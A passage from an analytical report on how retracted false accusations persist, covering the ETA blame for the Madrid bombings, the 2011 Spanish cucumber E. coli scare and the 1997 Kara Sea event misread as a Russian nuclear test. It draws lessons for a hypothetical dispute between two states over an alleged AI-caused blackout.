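Amending the text would have required a new vote, and presumably no government wanted to propose one on behalf of a terrorist group. Unlike ETA, Belmar is a state with diplomats who could press for a correction. The uncorrected resolution probably has little direct effect on public belief, since few people read Security Council resolutions, but anyone who still wants to blame ETA can cite it.

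### From ETA to a wider plot

Spain's National Court tried the Madrid bombings case in 2007 and that October convicted 21 people, who were Islamist militants and Spaniards who had helped them obtain explosives. The court found no evidence that ETA had taken part. Reinares (2015), in *Why did the Madrid train bombings divide, not unite Spaniards?*, agrees that there is no direct or indirect evidence that ETA was involved.

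The accusation changed soon after the election, when some members of the People's Party began to claim that ETA and al-Qaeda had worked together. According to the Catalan journalists' association, the Col·legi de Periodistes de Catalunya (2024), certain media began to allege a broader plot as the arguments for ETA's guilt weakened. This plot involved Spanish and foreign security services and the Socialist Party, which had won the election. In September 2006, El País (2006) reported that the People's Party was about to press parliament for further investigation. By then, Acebes was casting doubt on an inquiry that senior police officers had carried out while he was their minister.

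The theory benefited its main promoters commercially. In *Conspiración y pseudocracia*, Sampedro Blanco (2009) points out that the newspaper *El Mundo* and the radio station COPE both rose to second place in their markets during these years. In his view, the theory also helped the People's Party keep its supporters mobilised and avoid answering for its failure to prevent the attack. Sampedro Blanco is a fierce critic of the party, but he also blames its opponents. The new prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, waited more than nine months before accusing Aznar's government of mass deception. Newspapers and broadcasters close to the Socialists mostly ignored the theory until it reached the courts, partly because their own early coverage had followed the official line. The accusation therefore went largely unanswered for long periods.

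Most of the People's Party leaders, though not Aznar, said after the judgment that they accepted it. According to Sampedro Blanco, they kept casting doubt on it, and nobody who had promoted the theory issued a correction. Ara's *The PP of 11-M remains obsessed with ETA* (2026) reports that on the anniversary in March 2026, Aznar still had not denied the conspiracy theories, though he avoided encouraging them. At the same event, a former interior minister from his party said that the attack "was carried out to change the political direction of Spain".

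The damage also reached people whom the original accusation had not mentioned. The Irish Times' *How fake news about the Madrid bombings continues to divide Spanish politics* reports that a COPE presenter accused Rodolfo Ruiz, a senior police officer on the case, of complicity in the attack. His wife killed herself, which the newspaper attributes to the stress. Strangers shouted abuse at a woman who had lost her son in the bombing and rejected the theory that ETA was responsible. People who stood in the way of the false charge had more to lose than ETA, whose record of murder meant that one false charge could not make its reputation much worse.

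### What Spaniards believed

Early polls in Spain asked about the causes of the attack rather than the culprits. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid research centre, 64% of Spaniards in May 2004 and 63% in February 2005 thought the attack would not have happened if Spain had not sided with the United States over Iraq. They presumably did not think ETA had acted alone, since it had no quarrel with Spain over Iraq. Between the two surveys, the share who thought the attack would have happened anyway grew from about two in ten to about three in ten. These people did not necessarily blame ETA, because jihadists might also have attacked Spain for other reasons.

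The best-known later figure comes from Sampedro Blanco, who is cited in the 2024 Irish Times article as saying that one in three Spaniards still believes ETA had some involvement. "Some involvement" can mean anything from planting the bombs to giving advice. Reinares wrote in 2015 that the division over who was to blame persisted but had become less visible. Without polls that repeated the same question over the years, it is impossible to say whether belief in ETA's guilt slowly declined, levelled off or partly recovered.

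Reinares thinks that most Spaniards, having stopped blaming ETA, were also wrong to blame the Iraq war. He dates the decision to attack Spain to a meeting in Karachi in December 2001, and says that the network behind the bombing began to form in March 2002, a year before the invasion of Iraq. If he is right, Iraq replaced ETA in most people's minds because it was a familiar explanation. Most people knew about ETA and Iraq, but few had noticed that Spanish police arrested more than 40 people for jihadist activities in 2003.

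The official explanation also seemed incomplete to people who doubted that the bombers could have carried out such an attack. According to Reinares, those who blamed ETA usually argued that a group of immigrants from a poor district of Madrid lacked the knowledge and skill, so more experienced terrorists must have helped them. This argument involved a good deal of prejudice, but it resembles the way readers of the warehouse story go back to the gas cylinders. A replacement cause displaces the retracted one only if people believe it could have produced the event.

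### Memory or repetition

Both countries had the conditions for a memory effect as well as a steady supply of repetition. Suppose that one country has a third of its public believing a false claim, and that none of them ever changes their mind. In another country, 20% of believers give up the claim each year, while politicians who repeat it win over 10% of everybody else. Belief there will also settle at a third, because 20% of one third equals 10% of two thirds. Yearly polls could not distinguish the two countries. But if the politicians fell silent, belief in the second country would drop to about 11% within five years, while in the first it would not move. (These numbers are invented.)

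Pollsters questioned a new sample each time about Iraq and Madrid, so their results cannot show whether the same people kept believing the false claims. Interviewing the same people every year would show this. The gap in belief between Fox and MSNBC audiences does not prove that Fox caused the belief, since people who already believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction may have preferred Fox.

The false memories that Lewandowsky and colleagues found in the spring of 2003 formed within weeks and despite explicit disconfirmations, so much of the problem existed before the long political argument about the war. The rise in belief in 2006 looks more like a response to new information, because it came just as news of the old munitions broke. People may instead have been forgetting the corrections faster than the claim, but that would probably have raised belief gradually.

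The case that repetition sustained false belief is stronger in Spain, because the accusation changed. Someone who simply failed to update after 14 March 2004 would still think that ETA planted the bombs, but the claim that police officers and foreign spies had helped cover up a plot against the government must have come from other people.

The day after the Madrid bombings, the radio station SER wrongly reported that police had found the remains of suicide bombers on the trains. A police spokesman denied it at once, and the station admitted its mistake and apologised. No party spent the following years defending the story. If pollsters asked Spaniards about it today, the share who still believed it would therefore be a better measure of how far a false claim persists through memory alone than the share who still blame ETA.

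## Spanish cucumbers and the 2011 E. coli outbreak

In late May 2011, the health authorities in Hamburg blamed Spanish cucumbers for a deadly outbreak of food poisoning. German officials withdrew the claim five days later and named a different food as the source ten days after that. Spanish exports still seem to have taken about eight months to recover, and one company that Hamburg had named hardly got its customers back. The damage should have faded quickly here, if such damage ever does, because Germany and Spain were partners in the European Union and nobody spent the following years defending the accusation, as some Spanish politicians and broadcasters had done with the accusation against ETA.

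### From cucumbers to sprouts

The outbreak began in northern Germany in early May. *Origin Detection During Food-borne Disease Outbreaks* counts 3,842 cases by 26 July, including 855 people with a severe complication that can destroy the kidneys, and 53 deaths. The cause was O104:H4, a rare strain of the bacterium E. coli. Most of the dates below come from the official German report, *EHEC Outbreak 2011* (Adolphs, Alt and colleagues, 2012), and from *Prospective Genomic Characterization of the German Enterohemorrhagic Escherichia coli O104:H4 Outbreak*.

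- 25 May: Two federal institutes advise people not to eat raw cucumbers, tomatoes or lettuce, because a study of the patients points to salad.
- 26 May: Hamburg's health senator, Cornelia Prüfer-Storcks, announces that a laboratory has found the bacteria on Spanish cucumbers. According to Just Food, the European Commission tells member states that organic cucumbers from two places in Spain are the source.
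- 31 May: German officials admit that the Spanish cucumbers did not cause the outbreak, as China Daily's *Spain losts over 500 jobs due to cucumber crisis* (2011) reports.
- 5 June: Suspicion turns to sprouts from a farm in Lower Saxony.
- 10 June: The federal institutes name the sprouts as the source and withdraw their advice about cucumbers, tomatoes and lettuce.
- 5 July: The Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) concludes that fenugreek seeds, which investigators traced to Egypt, very probably brought the bacteria to the farm.

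The cucumbers did carry EHEC, a group of bacteria that make a toxin that can cause the same kind of illness. The laboratory detected the bacteria through their DNA. But EHEC infects about 900 people in Germany in an ordinary year, so finding it on a cucumber did not show that cucumbers had caused this outbreak. To show that, the laboratory had to match the strain to the one in patients, O104:H4, and Germany had no established test for it when the outbreak began. The BfR and a French agency published one at the end of May. Hamburg had blamed the cucumbers before anyone could check for a match. When the BfR examined the bacteria from the cucumbers, it found that they did not match those from the patients.

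This made the retraction awkward. Prüfer-Storcks said the cucumbers were still a health hazard even if they had not caused the epidemic, Just Food reported. She was right, but her statement gave shoppers little reason to buy Spanish cucumbers that week. On the day of the retraction, the BfR repeated its advice against eating raw cucumbers from anywhere, according to the list of opinions in its *EHEC enterohemorrhagic Escherichia coli*.

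Investigators identified the sprouts by comparing the places where people fell ill with the farm's delivery records, rather than through laboratory tests. Adolphs and colleagues report that laboratories examined more than 8,000 samples of vegetables, sprouts and seeds and found the outbreak strain only on food from patients' households, which the patients had probably contaminated themselves. The public mostly accepted the new explanation anyway. In August 2011 the BfR surveyed 1,002 people in Germany, of whom 931 had heard of the outbreak. Of those 931, 74% said they understood why officials had withdrawn the advice about salad vegetables, and 23% said they did not.

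Another result from the same survey may reflect a lingering effect of the accusation. When asked which other foods could carry EHEC, about a third of the 931 respondents named tomatoes and cucumbers, while far fewer named meat, even though the bacteria live in the guts of cattle. Cucumbers can carry EHEC, so this result does not prove that anyone still believed the accusation, and the survey had no question about Spain.

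### Eight months of weaker exports

Spanish growers felt the effects within days. The Independent's *Spain takes on Germany after cucumber scare cripples farm exports* describes a sign at a Berlin market advertising that it sold no Spanish products. In Almería, the south-eastern province whose greenhouses supply much of Europe, a worker for one grower had loaded two trucks for Romania when the buyers said they wanted nothing grown in Spain.

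Cabrera Sánchez and Uclés Aguilera give customs data for Almería province in *Análisis de la campaña hortofrutícola de Almería* (2011). The national figures come from FEPEX, the Spanish exporters' federation, as reported in Fructidor's *Exports of fruits and vegetables increase in 2011* (2012) and *Spanish exports to rise again* (2012).

| Exports | Month | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
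| Almería's produce, by weight | May 2011 | +2.9% |
| Almería's produce, by weight | June 2011 | -26.7% |
| Almería's produce, by value | June 2011 | -30.7% |
| All Spanish fruit and vegetables, by weight | June 2011 | -10% |
| All Spanish fruit and vegetables, by weight | July 2011 | -23.5% |
| All Spanish fruit and vegetables, by weight | August 2011 | -6% |
| All Spanish fruit and vegetables, by weight | June 2012 | +10% |

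National exports fell furthest in July, well after officials had cleared the cucumbers and blamed the sprouts. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise left exports in June 2012 about 1% below their June 2010 level. The volume had therefore nearly recovered within a year, but it was still below the level it would have reached if the growth from before the outbreak had continued.

Almería's loss in June came mostly from unsold vegetables, since the average export price fell only from about 60 to 57 cents a kilo. The size of the loss depends heavily on the year chosen for comparison. June 2010 was unusually good, and the tonnage in June 2011 was only 7% below June 2009. Growers elsewhere around the Mediterranean also had a good harvest in 2011, so Almería would have lost some sales anyway.

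The accusation did little harm to Almería's cucumber sales because growers had sold most of the crop before it was made. Over the whole season, the average price of cucumbers fell by 1% and export volume rose by 9.6%. Cabrera Sánchez and Uclés Aguilera conclude that the scare did more harm to other crops that growers still had to sell. The loss would have been much larger if the scare had come a few months earlier.

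In *Measuring the impact of crises in the horticultural sector*, Pérez-Mesa, Sanchez-Fernández and Serrano-Arcos (2019) give the best estimate of how long the damage lasted. They modelled Spain's monthly vegetable exports to the EU from 2006 to 2017 and looked for months in which earnings were lower than the quantities sold would normally bring in. Starting with May 2011, they extended the crisis period month by month as long as the effect remained statistically detectable and the model did not fit worse. They estimated that the damage lasted eight months, with earnings about 4% below average and a total loss of €98 million, or 2.6% of a year's exports.

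The estimate is rough, because it is significant only at the 10% level and the same data served both to choose the duration and to test the effect. The model also takes the quantity exported as given, so it may miss part of what growers lost when buyers ordered less. But the eight-month duration, from May to the end of December, agrees with what exporters said at the time. In the Spanish trade magazine *Agricultura* (2012), José María Pozancos of FEPEX said that sales had broken off in June and recovered only in January 2012. Export earnings rose by 6% up to May but were 7% lower from June to December, according to Fructidor's *Report of the 2011 Spanish exports*.

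Some loss estimates from the crisis were much too high. The Irish Examiner's *Jumping to conclusions costly* put losses at €200 million a week for cucumber growers alone, but in an average week of 2011 Spain earned about €165 million from all its fruit and vegetable exports. The outbreak also did not cause all of that year's losses. Almería's export earnings were already below the previous year's in February and March, before the outbreak began.

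Pérez-Mesa and colleagues also applied their model to an accusation that was true. In December 2006, a German laboratory reported an unauthorised insecticide in Spanish peppers, and German supermarkets began replacing them with peppers from Israel and the Netherlands. The estimated loss was €26 million over four months. The false accusation against cucumbers therefore seems to have cost Spain more, even though officials withdrew it in five days, presumably because people were dying in the 2011 outbreak.

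### How much of this the accusation caused

The warning about raw salad covered cucumbers from every country, began a day before Hamburg named Spain and continued for ten days after the retraction. Half of the Germans in the BfR survey who knew of the outbreak said they had changed their behaviour to protect themselves. Many growers would have lost sales even if Hamburg had never mentioned Spain.

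Dutch growers provide a partial comparison, since they sold the same vegetables to the same customers. For the main crops, Spain's exports within the EU fell by a larger percentage in June than the Netherlands', which suggests that the accusation did some extra harm. However, the Netherlands lost more tonnes of cucumbers because its season was in full swing, so the differences between the two countries reflect the timing of their seasons as well as the accusation.

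The official advice did not mention fruit, but vendors in several countries cancelled orders for Spanish peaches and nectarines, and the price of Spanish watermelons roughly halved. On 3 June, three days after the retraction, *Catalan agriculture suffers from the “cucumber crisis” due to Germany’s premature accusations* (Pericay Coll, 2011) reported that thousands of tonnes of oranges might rot in storage near the Ebro delta. Suspicion of anything Spanish explains the drop in orange sales more easily than a fear of raw vegetables does.

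This suspicion doesn't seem to have stayed strongest in Germany for long. Over the whole of 2011, Spanish fruit and vegetable exports fell by 3% to Germany and by 7% to France. If German shoppers had kept believing the accusation while others forgot it, exports to Germany should have fallen more.

### Russia's ban

Russia banned fresh vegetables from Germany and Spain and then, on 2 June, from the whole EU. By then German officials had cleared the Spanish cucumbers. Medical Xpress' *Russia to resume buying Dutch, Belgian vegetables* (2011) reports that Russia lifted the ban for the Netherlands and Belgium on 28 June. Spain followed on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *Russia lifts vegetable import ban on Czech Republic, Greece* (2011). Claims Journal's *Russia Fully Lifts EU Vegetable Ban* (2011) reports that the ban ended for Germany, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia on 9 August.

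Spain therefore regained access to the Russian market a month after the retraction, but more than five weeks before the country that had accused it. By then the ban had more to do with where people were ill, and perhaps with politics, than with the accusation against Spain. OSW's *Embargo Russia's trade policy a tactic without a strategy* (2011) argues that Russia uses embargoes mainly as a tool of foreign policy, and the dispute complicated its talks on joining the World Trade Organization. The ban cost Almería little directly, since Russia took only about 0.3% of the province's exports that season.

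### Compensation from Brussels and Hamburg

The European Commission reacted quickly by EU standards, offering support for tomatoes, lettuce, cucumbers, peppers and courgettes that growers withdrew from sale between 26 May and 30 June. The scheme paid at most half of the usual June price, according to FDBusiness' *€210 Million EU Emergency Aid Package for Fresh Vegetables Producers*. The Commission raised the total from €210 million to €227 million after claims showed more damage than expected. Spain received €71 million of this, according to Expatica's *EU ups E.coli compensation to veg farmers to 227 mln euros*. That is almost three quarters of the export loss that Pérez-Mesa and colleagues estimate, although the two figures cover different months and crops.

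The aid compensated growers for a market collapse, not for a false accusation. Poland, which nobody had accused, received €46 million, and Germany itself received €16 million. The scheme did not cover oranges and peaches, so it left out the losses most clearly caused by the accusation.

The Spanish company Frunet, which Hamburg had named, tried to recover the rest of its losses in court. It filed a claim against the city in November 2011, according to The Local's *Spanish sue Hamburg for E.coli cucumber warning* (2011). Food Safety News' *German court Spanish cucumber grower should be compensated for being wrongly accused* (2015) reports that a German court found in its favour almost four years later. The city announced an appeal, and the two sides settled about six years after the outbreak.

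HortiDaily's *Germany to pay compensation for 2011 EHEC crisis* reports that the court required Hamburg to pay only for the additional loss caused by naming the companies, not for the losses the outbreak caused across the industry. Frunet's trader, Richard Soepenberg, said the two were very difficult to separate. The claim was for €2.28 million, and the payment was reportedly a six-figure sum, less than half of that. Growers of rocket and other vegetables who sued over the general warning about salad got nothing, according to the BfR.

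Frunet sold nothing for weeks, and few of its customers returned even after it was clear that the company had nothing to do with the outbreak. This is the clearest lasting loss in the case, but national export figures would not show it, because Spain's total stays the same when a supermarket replaces one Spanish supplier with another.

### What two rival states would lack

Several things probably helped Spain recover, though a single case cannot show how much each of them mattered.

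The cucumbers were in Hamburg, so German scientists could test them in their own laboratories without having to ask Spain for access or trust its answers. If Arden accuses Belmar of losing control of an AI system, however, the best evidence is likely to be on Belmar's computers, and Arden's public may not believe what Belmar chooses to release.

The sprouts also accounted for the illnesses, and the warehouse experiments suggest that a replacement cause helps people stop relying on a retracted one. New infections had been declining since the end of May, so people could see the danger pass, which they cannot do with a supposedly hidden accident.

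The accusation was also milder than a charge of concealment, because people could believe Hamburg's claim that Spanish cucumbers were contaminated without believing that the Spanish government was lying. Even so, Cabrera Sánchez and Uclés Aguilera were troubled by how readily everyone had believed the claim. They feared that people were coming to routinely suspect Spanish produce in food scares.

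Private buyers caused most of the damage, but they place new orders frequently and can change their minds without a vote or a treaty. Almería's growers also had a new season starting in September. By contrast, sanctions or a ban on a rival's technology would stay in place until a government lifted them, as Russia's ban did.

Spain could also draw on a common EU fund, and a Spanish company could sue a German city in a German court and win. Rival states seldom have a shared fund or this kind of legal remedy, and the United States refused to compensate China after the search of the Yinhe.

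Even between partners, some people had an interest in keeping the suspicion alive. A Spanish farmers' union official told *Agricultura* (2011) that French growers' organisations were running campaigns claiming that Spanish produce was cheap because Spain skimped on food safety. The French growers could profit from the cucumber story even if it was false. Companies in Arden that compete with Belmar's AI firms would have a similar motive, and probably more sympathy from their own government.

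## The 1997 Kara Sea earthquake that was taken for a Russian nuclear test

In August 1997, the United States suspected Russia of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. It had no access to the site, so it had to rely mainly on satellite pictures and faint vibrations in the ground. The vibrations almost certainly came from an earthquake under the sea. The US government took eleven weeks to say publicly that the event was not nuclear, and even then it would not call it an earthquake.

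The suspicion was serious because both countries had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty the year before. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small. President Bill Clinton was about to submit it to the US Senate, where it needed a two-thirds majority, and many senators doubted that anyone could catch a country that tested in secret.

### From a tremor to a diplomatic protest

The event had a magnitude of about 3.5 and took place early on Saturday 16 August. Within about an hour, computers at a data centre in Arlington, Virginia, had automatically located it in the Kara Sea, well away from the Russian test site. The centre collected signals from the new worldwide network for monitoring the treaty.

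The CIA nevertheless sent senior officials a secret alert on 18 August, saying that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test. Smith (1997), in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, gives the fullest account of what followed. The alert came from the Nuclear Test Intelligence Committee, a CIA-chaired group of about ten specialists. Two days later, the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president, called a meeting of several agencies. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to hear a strong complaint, and the senior US diplomat in Moscow delivered a similar one to the Foreign Ministry.

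The government tried to keep all this secret, but it also drafted a statement to use if the story leaked. The statement mentioned a seismic event "with explosive characteristics" near the test range. On 28 August *The Washington Times* reported that US officials suspected a Russian nuclear test, and other newspapers followed the next day. A spokesman for Russia's atomic energy ministry told Bellona (1997), a Norwegian environmental group, that the tremor was natural and came from the bottom of the Kara Sea. The US State Department said publicly that it could neither confirm a test nor rule out an earthquake, according to the Acronym Institute's *Scare Over Seismic Event in Russia* (1997).

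The Pentagon had good evidence against the story before it appeared. On 21 August Frode Ringdal, director of the Norwegian seismological centre NORSAR, faxed the head of the Pentagon's nuclear treaty office to say that the event was at sea and at least 100 km from the test site. Sykes (1997), in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*, points out that this official was the only scientist *The Washington Times* quoted by name a week later.

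### How the event ended up on the island

US satellites had photographed Russians at the test site lowering equipment into the ground and running cables from the holes to nearby buildings. One analyst called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for past nuclear tests. Russia said it was carrying out subcritical experiments, which use ordinary explosives to compress nuclear material without starting a chain reaction. The treaty allows these, and the United States was doing the same in Nevada, with preparations that look almost identical from above. A US Air Force plane searched for radioactivity downwind of the Russian site on 14 August and found none.

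Analysts who already suspected a test then misread the seismic signals. An earthquake or explosion sends out fast compressional waves (P waves) and slower shear waves (S waves). The gap between their arrival times gives the distance to the event, at roughly 8 km per second of gap, but not its direction. By chance, a Finnish station that the United States used to monitor the test site was almost exactly as far from the site as from the earthquake, so the gap there looked the same as it had for the last Soviet test on the island, in 1990.

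Recordings from other stations distinguished the two places. At Kevo, also in Finland but outside the official network, the gap between the P and S waves was about eight seconds longer than in 1990. Richards and Kim (1997) note in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* that this difference alone rules out the test site. The S waves at Kevo were also strong compared with the P waves. This is typical of an earthquake, in which rock slides along a fault instead of being compressed by a blast.

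The CIA's committee, however, discarded the signals from stations in Russia and Sweden because it considered their sensors poorly calibrated. The best-placed station in the region, in northern Norway, was under repair. With so little data left, the committee concluded that the event had probably happened at sea but could have happened at the test site. But the alert stated without qualification that the event had occurred at the test site, and it gave the coordinates of an earlier Russian nuclear test. Intelligence officials later told Smith that they could not explain this mistake.

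van der Vink, Park and colleagues (1998), in *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty*, blame the method more than bad luck. If the committee had used all the available data, it would have known within hours that the event was offshore.

The coincidence was also less remarkable than it seemed. Sykes counts five small earthquakes on or near Novaya Zemlya in the eleven years from 1986. If the Russians did suspicious-looking work there for an assumed two months each year, an earthquake would coincide with it about once every 13 years. Analysts should have compared the likelihood of such a coincidence with the chance that Russia would risk breaking the treaty for a very small explosion. Sykes calculates that a nuclear blast that produced these signals would have had a yield of about 50 tons of TNT, too little for a reliable test of the first stage of a modern weapon.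 Similar coincidences happened in the United States. In September 1997 an earthquake struck the Nevada test site shortly before a subcritical experiment.

### A correction that left the cause open

The government gave up the claim in stages, and different parts of it did so at different times.

| Date in 1997 | Who | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August | NORSAR's director | At sea, at least 100 km from the test site |
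| 4 September | US Air Force, in a classified study | About 130 km from the site, probably an earthquake |
| Early September | The CIA's committee, in a classified report | At sea and unrelated to the activity on the island |
| 11 September | British government scientists | Similar to an earthquake in the Kara Sea in 1986 |
| 20 October | Robert Bell of the NSC | Either an earthquake or an explosion |
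| 4 November | The CIA, publicly | Not nuclear, but either an earthquake or an explosion |

At a press conference on 20 October, Bell said that the United States had never accused Russia of a nuclear test, so it had no accusation to retract. The Arms Control Association's *The Issues Behind the CTB Treaty Ratification Debate* prints his remarks. His claim was consistent with the official public statements, which had all left open the possibility of an earthquake. But van der Vink and colleagues say that the United States asserted in its diplomatic protest of 20 August that a nuclear explosion had probably taken place at the test site. Most people would call that an accusation, even though the government made it in private and added "probably".

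Bell's position would make it almost impossible to correct a leaked accusation. Unnamed officials tell a newspaper that a rival has probably cheated, while official spokesmen say only that they are looking into it. If the claim turns out to be false, the public has already heard it, but nobody has to withdraw it because nobody made it on the record.

Two weeks later the CIA issued a statement after its director, George Tenet, had asked four outside experts to review the case. The CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) says that the event was in the Kara Sea, was "almost certainly" unconnected with the activity on Novaya Zemlya and was not nuclear. It adds that experts could not say for certain whether the event was an explosion or an earthquake.

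This partial retraction contradicted the claim that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon, but it did not mention the discarded data or the wrong coordinates, or say that the first alert had been mistaken. The CIA said instead that analysts had responded as quickly as policymakers expected. The statement was marked for use only in response to questions. A chronology by CRS, the research service of the US Congress, nonetheless records a *Washington Post* report that the administration had "formally dropped its claim", which Bell had said the administration never made.

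The CIA could have named an earthquake as the cause, an explanation many seismologists had endorsed. A replacement cause of this kind had helped readers of the warehouse story. The CIA instead left the matter open, which gave readers no clear alternative to the nuclear test. Its statement also kept "explosion" as one of two possibilities and confirmed that Russia had conducted experiments related to nuclear weapons nearby. Anyone who still suspected Russia could easily connect the possible explosion to those experiments.

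Arden's minister would make the same mistake if she announced that no AI system had caused the blackout, but that experts could not tell whether the cause was a transformer fault or sabotage. People who distrusted Belmar would probably settle on sabotage. The experiments described earlier did not test a retraction that offers two possible causes, one of them similar to the original accusation, so nobody knows how much less effective it would be than a retraction that offers only one.

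The CIA's caution had some scientific support. NORSAR's *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997) says the event was certainly at sea and describes a smaller tremor from the same place four hours later, a common sign of an earthquake. But it found the comparison of P and S waves inconclusive and reached no firm conclusion about the cause. Sykes, Richards and Kim thought the evidence for an earthquake was clear. Eugene Herrin, a seismology adviser to the US military, told Smith in October that the event was unambiguously an earthquake. He then served on the panel behind the November statement.

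A government should not claim more certainty than it has, even if naming a definite cause would make its retraction more effective. But the CIA could have said that the event was very probably an earthquake, just as it said that the event was "almost certainly" not connected with the test site.

The agency also demanded stronger evidence for an earthquake than it had demanded for an explosion. One intelligence official told Smith that the CIA preferred to base its judgments on "positive evidence" and had little data on earlier earthquakes in the area. Yet in August, the committee had been willing to suggest a nuclear test from partial data. Requiring more evidence to rule out a test makes some sense for an agency whose worst failure would be to miss a real one, but it also means that a false accusation will last longer than the evidence for it.

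### Whether the accusation helped defeat the treaty

Relations with Russia seem to have suffered little. Bell said in October 1997 that the two governments were still discussing ways to make their test sites more open, and was cautiously optimistic about an agreement. Russia's parliament voted for the test ban treaty in 2000. A senior Russian scientist told Sykes that the same accusation would have seriously raised tensions at the height of the Cold War, which suggests the scientist thought it had not done so in 1997.

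The treaty met more resistance in Washington. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya* reports that a Russian Foreign Ministry spokesman suspected from the start that the charges were connected with the coming Senate debate. By 30 August, *The Washington Times* was reporting that the suspected test raised new questions about whether anyone could verify compliance with the treaty. Keeny predicted in *Aftershocks From the Novaya Zemlya Earthquake* that if the government kept saying it was studying the matter, the treaty's opponents would treat this as both a cover-up of a Russian test and proof that verification was impossible.

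Someone who alleges a cover-up has to believe that Russia tested a weapon, but someone who says that the treaty cannot be verified can accept the retraction. They can argue that if the world's best-equipped intelligence services needed eleven weeks to rule out a nuclear test, and still could not say what had happened, they might easily miss a real one. The CIA strengthened this argument by saying in its statement that the events showed how difficult it was to identify very small tests.

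Van der Vink and colleagues reported in 1998 that people were citing the false accusation to argue that the treaty was unverifiable and that the Senate should reject it. Richards and Kim, who supported the treaty, argued that the network had located a tiny earthquake quickly and correctly, and that only the US agencies had performed badly. The White House said the confusion showed why the world needed the treaty, which would let countries request explanations and inspections.

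The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48 (Kudrik, 1999). There is little evidence that the earthquake contributed much to this result. Senator Jon Kyl opened the case against the treaty on 8 October with a long speech in which he called it "totally unverifiable" but did not mention the Kara Sea (Congressional Record, 1999). Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, also attacked verification that day without mentioning the 1997 event (Congressional Record, 1999).

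Both senators spent much more time on whether US nuclear weapons would remain safe and reliable without tests. On verification, they argued that a country could hide a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which muffles the seismic waves. The treaty also fell at least 18 votes short of the two thirds it needed, and it is unlikely that so many senators would have voted differently if the earthquake had never happened.

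A newer suspicion was more prominent in the debate. On 3 October, *The Washington Post* reported that Russia might have carried out two small nuclear explosions on Novaya Zemlya in September 1999, and that the CIA could not monitor such tests precisely enough to be sure. Kyl cited press reports of both the CIA's doubts and a suspected Russian test. According to Bellona, Russia described the September events as subcritical experiments.

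These suspicions concerned real activity at the test site, whereas the 1997 alert had wrongly attributed an earthquake at sea to the site. Correcting that alert could not settle what happened in 1999. Sykes (2000), in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate*, reports that the Norwegian network detected nothing from the site on 23 September, one of the suspected dates. He calculates that any nuclear explosion that day must have been smaller than about one ton, or about 15 tons if the Russians had muffled it. This does not rule out a test, but a test that small would have had little military value.

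Sykes suspects a more indirect link. He argues that because nobody replaced or strongly reprimanded the people who had mishandled the 1997 event, the same team "undoubtedly" misinformed senators in 1999. He offers no direct evidence for this. Sykes knows the subject as well as anyone, but he was also a committed supporter of the treaty, and this claim is much less well supported than his seismology.

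The false accusation may have made some senators more receptive to the later one. Showing this would require evidence of what individual senators thought about verification before August 1997, and many had probably already made up their minds. Opponents of test bans had been saying for about 45 years that other countries would cheat undetected.

### Analysts and officials

Most people in the experiments on retractions were students or members of the public. Richards Heuer, who spent much of his career at the CIA, doubted that professional analysts would do better, even though they are trained to weigh evidence and can see the original data. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), he warned analysts that an impression can persist after the evidence behind it has been completely discredited.

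Heuer relied mainly on laboratory experiments. In one, people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and the experimenters told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly. Even after learning that this feedback had nothing to do with their answers, the people who had been praised still thought they were better at the task. They had presumably found reasons for their success and continued to believe them.

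He thought the problem was worse in intelligence work, because new information rarely discredits a source as completely as an experimenter can. Suppose an analyst is told that an enemy controls one of her informants. She can doubt this, or decide that his earlier reports were true anyway. Either way, her existing belief affects how she judges the evidence against it. Some officials responded similarly once it was clear that the Kara Sea event had happened offshore. According to Sykes, they wondered whether Russia had set off a bomb on the island immediately after the earthquake, or had drilled holes in the seabed in advance for two bombs, the second of which caused the later tremor.

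*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups generally responded more alike than political scientists tend to assume. The comparison was not about retracted claims, so it is only indirect evidence, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that officials are immune to the continued influence effect.

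US officials had also clung to an earlier accusation, that the Soviet Union was exceeding the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests set by a treaty signed in 1974. Two Air Force seismologists found that the official formula overestimated the size of Soviet tests. Sykes, who sat on a panel that reviewed their work, says officials never asked the panel to meet again after most of its members agreed with the seismologists. Richards and Kim write that changing the procedures took more than ten years of wrangling. Each country finally let the other measure one of its explosions close to the site, which settled the question.

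In 1997 many experts dropped the false claim quickly. British and Norwegian scientists never seem to have believed it, and within three weeks the Air Force thought the event was probably an earthquake. Rejecting the claim was easier for them because they hadn't written the alert. The committee that had written it, which one official described as "the last to join the crowd", took longer to drop the claim.

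Part of the delay was due to communication rather than psychology. In mid-October Bell, who worked at the White House, told Smith that, according to the technical assessment, the event was "more likely than not explosive in nature". By then the CIA had concluded that it had no evidence of an explosion, but Bell apparently did not know this. Many Americans in 2004 were similarly unaware of the corrected findings about Iraq's weapons.

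Officials also have reasons to keep quiet after they have changed their minds. Sykes writes that once an allegation has gone up the chain of command, senior people find it hard to say that it was false. In September 1997 the Pentagon withdrew permission for the head of the data centre in Arlington to speak to about 200 specialists at a scientific meeting. He had planned to present his findings, including the conclusion that the event was most likely an earthquake. The official who cancelled the talk told Smith that the reason was timing, not censorship.

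Correcting earlier false alarms did not prevent new ones. Sykes describes five small earthquakes near Novaya Zemlya, four of which Pentagon officials had called suspicious or ambiguous. One was a tremor in January 1996, more than 200 km from the test site. *The Washington Post* mentioned in August 1997 that the government had later decided it was an earthquake, so the correction had reached at least some newspaper readers. It does not seem to have made the CIA's committee much more careful that month.

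### The accusation about Lop Nur

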